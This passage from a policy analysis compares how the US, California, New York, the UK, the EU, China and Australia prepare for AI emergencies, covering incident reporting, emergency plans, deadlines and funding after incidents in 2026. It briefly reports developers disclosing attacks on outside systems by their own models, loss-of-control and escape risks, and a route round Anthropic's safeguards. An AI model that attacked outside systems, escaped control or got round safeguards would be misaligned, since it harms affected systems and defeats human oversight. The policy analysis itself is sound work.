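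The code covers theft under its security duties, which require developers to protect their models, rather than as one of the four systemic risks. It counts model weights among the things that a serious breach can expose. The code's weak point is what happens after a report. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers, but national governments run most of Europe's emergency services and police, so a company can report on time without any national authority knowing what to do next.

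### China's emergency plan and its everyday rules

China has gone furthest in putting AI into general emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as events to monitor and prevent. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should establish systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Both came before Anthropic detected the Chinese-linked espionage campaign of autumn 2025 and before the incidents of 2026.

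The standards committee TC260 issued a more detailed guide for providers of generative AI services in September 2025. It has four levels of severity and ten categories of incident, including AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors. It also takes companies through China's usual four phases of emergency management: preparation, early warning, response and recovery. A separate TC260 framework covers weapons of mass destruction, and its 2025 update made preventing loss of control a principle.

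The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. That description is generous, because the national plan only includes AI in a list, and the committee's guide advises companies rather than assigning roles to ministries. The guide does not identify which official may order a data centre to shut down.

China's binding rules also have a different emphasis. Since 2023, public AI services that could influence opinion have had to register, pass a security assessment and uphold "core socialist values". A 2025 technical standard covers 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, commercial fairness and prohibited content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* concludes that existing measures mainly address content and ordinary security, not catastrophe. It calls for regulators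 to require tests for catastrophic dangers, which suggests that the emergency plan has not yet led to such tests.

Companies' voluntary work hasn't closed the gap. Seventeen Chinese developers promised in December 2024 to test their models before release. But a survey by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI found only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Others may have tested in private, as DeepSeek reportedly has for hacking and self-replication. Officials can ask for unpublished results, but hospitals, banks and foreign governments can't prepare for dangers they haven't heard about.

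### Australia's missing category

Australia took the opposite approach and decided to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 promised to consider how AI harms fit there, but The Strategist argues that they don't. The framework assigns each kind of hazard a lead minister, a coordinating department and a plan. The nearest category is a cyber incident, defined as a threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. If someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, the cybersecurity minister would lead the response even though no computer had been attacked, with a plan and contacts meant for cyber incidents.

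The Medicare portal incident later in 2026 only partly supports this argument. It was a break-in, so it fitted the cyber category well, and a new category wouldn't have sped up the handling of the warning. However, The Strategist also recommended that officials get to know AI companies and data-centre operators before a crisis and agree who may authorise what. It published that advice in February, about seven months before OpenAI sent its warning to a public mailbox.

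The Strategist also recommends changing Australia's infrastructure-security law, which doesn't treat frontier AI computing as a distinct source of risk. If the government applied the law to large AI data centres, operators would have to manage the risk and share information. This could help with theft, loss of control and cyberattacks, and it would work even though Australia has no frontier developer. The government later decided to consider mandatory incident reporting, which would supply the information that these operators and officials need.

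### How the priorities changed

The American sequence of 2026 fits the suspicion that governments prepare for whatever has just happened. The table sets it beside two cases abroad.

| Event | What officials did next | Danger they addressed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | June: Trump signs the order on AI and cybersecurity | Misuse for hacking |
| June: the government hears of a way round Anthropic's safeguards | June: it forces two models offline | Misuse for hacking |
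| July and August: developers disclose attacks by their own models | September to December: the accord and its timetable | Models that enter outside systems |
| Early 2026: the AI agent OpenClaw spreads through Chinese offices | Regulators restrict it in state-owned companies and agencies | Data security and unintended actions |
| September: Australia learns of the Medicare breach | It agrees to consider mandatory reporting | Late warnings from developers |

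Timing alone doesn't prove that an event caused the response, but there is some direct evidence. The Center for American Progress attributes the June order to Mythos, and the AFP report in Khaleej Times links the growing concern in Washington to the incidents at OpenAI. China's response to OpenClaw also followed specific warnings from the country's computer emergency team that the agent could misunderstand its user and delete emails or important business data.

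Reacting to events is often sensible, but it can miss risks that have not produced a visible event. Mythos was real evidence about hacking ability, and ignoring the July attack would have been negligent. But no large-scale AI-assisted biological attack had taken place, and the June order did not mention biology. Theft of weights leaves little public evidence. Officials instead heard repeated complaints about distillation, and Washington produced a memo and a bill on it.

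European, Californian and Chinese documents named loss of control as a danger in 2025, before the incidents of 2026. Expert assessment can therefore get a danger officially recognized without a crisis, but it seems less able to get governments to respond. China had a national plan but still lacked mandatory tests for catastrophic abilities, and California's reporting law didn't stop OpenAI's staff from continuing their test in June.

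Assessment can also focus a government's attention too narrowly. Once the NSA has a benchmark for hacking, officials will regularly get evidence from it about hacking, but none about biology or escape. That will make it easier to justify the next budget request for cyber defence, even if the other dangers have grown just as fast. Separate tests for each danger would avoid this bias but require more staff.

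Lobbying affected at least the details. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a rejected draft from May gave the government up to 90 days of early access to covered models. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order has 30. Other people may also have wanted a shorter period, and the analysis doesn't establish who persuaded the president. Thirty days is little time for a test such as the biology trial with novices, which took eight weeks.

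Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers are privately planning for a public revolt after a catastrophe, most likely a large cyberattack. They expect no regulation to pass for now, so they are educating members of Congress and trying to shape the laws that leaders would turn to after a catastrophe. If legislators have not drafted their own laws by then, they may have to use the industry's drafts.

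People in the industry disagree, however. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, dismissed the fear as a panic. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the companies are responsible for safety and argued that a pause would let China race ahead.

That rivalry strongly influences American priorities. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". A government that believes this has good reason to stop foreign spies and hackers, but also to avoid measures that slow its own developers. Controls against theft by a rival therefore have a political advantage over strict rules on internal testing, even if the testing rules would prevent more harm. The June withdrawal is an exception, since the administration accepted a commercial cost to keep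 a model from foreign users. Stratfor warned that such limits could help Chinese competitors sell their own models abroad.

### Whether money and staff follow the warnings

The June order gave several American agencies urgent work but no new budget. It directed the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools to find software flaws, and made everything in the order subject to available funds. It also expanded one route for hiring cybersecurity specialists, at a time when CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, was already short of staff.

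The upper estimate for independent testing, $75 million in the first year, is small relative to the danger officials describe, and less than a tenth of the roughly $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley's package allowed for AI. Kupor's contingency fund may eventually provide more money, but it is still only a plan to seek funding, so it couldn't yet be used to pay investigators during an emergency.

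Deadlines are another measure of priority. The June order gave federal agencies 30 days for most of its cyber-defence tasks and 60 days to design the review of models. Companies that signed the September accord have 124 days from signing to put minimum internal controls in place, and no agency can penalise them for being late. By this measure, the federal government still ranks defence against hackers well above control of the developers' own systems.

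Britain is unusual because it committed money early. In 2023 the government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI, and the institute could later hire specialists and test models in several areas of risk. This is partly why British officials could publish their own results on Mythos Preview instead of relying on Anthropic's.

In the EU, China and the two American states, developers pay for most of the required or recommended work. This is fair, since they create the risk and profit from the models. It also makes the public effort look larger than it is, because a government can impose a reporting duty at almost no cost to itself.

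| Government | Dangers it names | Who leads | Duty or plan | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Mainly cyber misuse; some attention to theft, biology and models entering outside systems | NSA for model designations; Clayton's force for coordination | Voluntary model review; voluntary accord | Existing funds; some cyber hiring; contingency money still only a plan |
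| California and New York | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control; California also covers security of weights | State authorities | Published safety frameworks and incident reports; New York's from 2027 | Developers bear most of the cost |
| United Kingdom | Misuse and loss of control in AISI's work; AI as a chronic risk in the 2023 register | AISI for testing, with no power to compel | Voluntary access to models; general emergency plans | £100 million announced in 2023; specialist staff |
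| European Union | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation; theft through security duties | AI Office for supervision; member states for most emergency response | Legal duties on developers; reports within two or five days for some serious incidents | Developers pay for compliance; officials supervise |
| China | Misuse, tampering and loss of control, mostly in guidance | Several bodies, without a clear public division of roles for an AI crisis | AI in the national emergency plan; a four-phase guide for companies | Providers pay for much of the preparation |
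| Australia | Any AI incident, mainly through cyber arrangements | Cybersecurity minister for cyber incidents; Home Affairs coordinates | Existing crisis framework; mandatory reporting under consideration | Mostly existing cyber and emergency staff |
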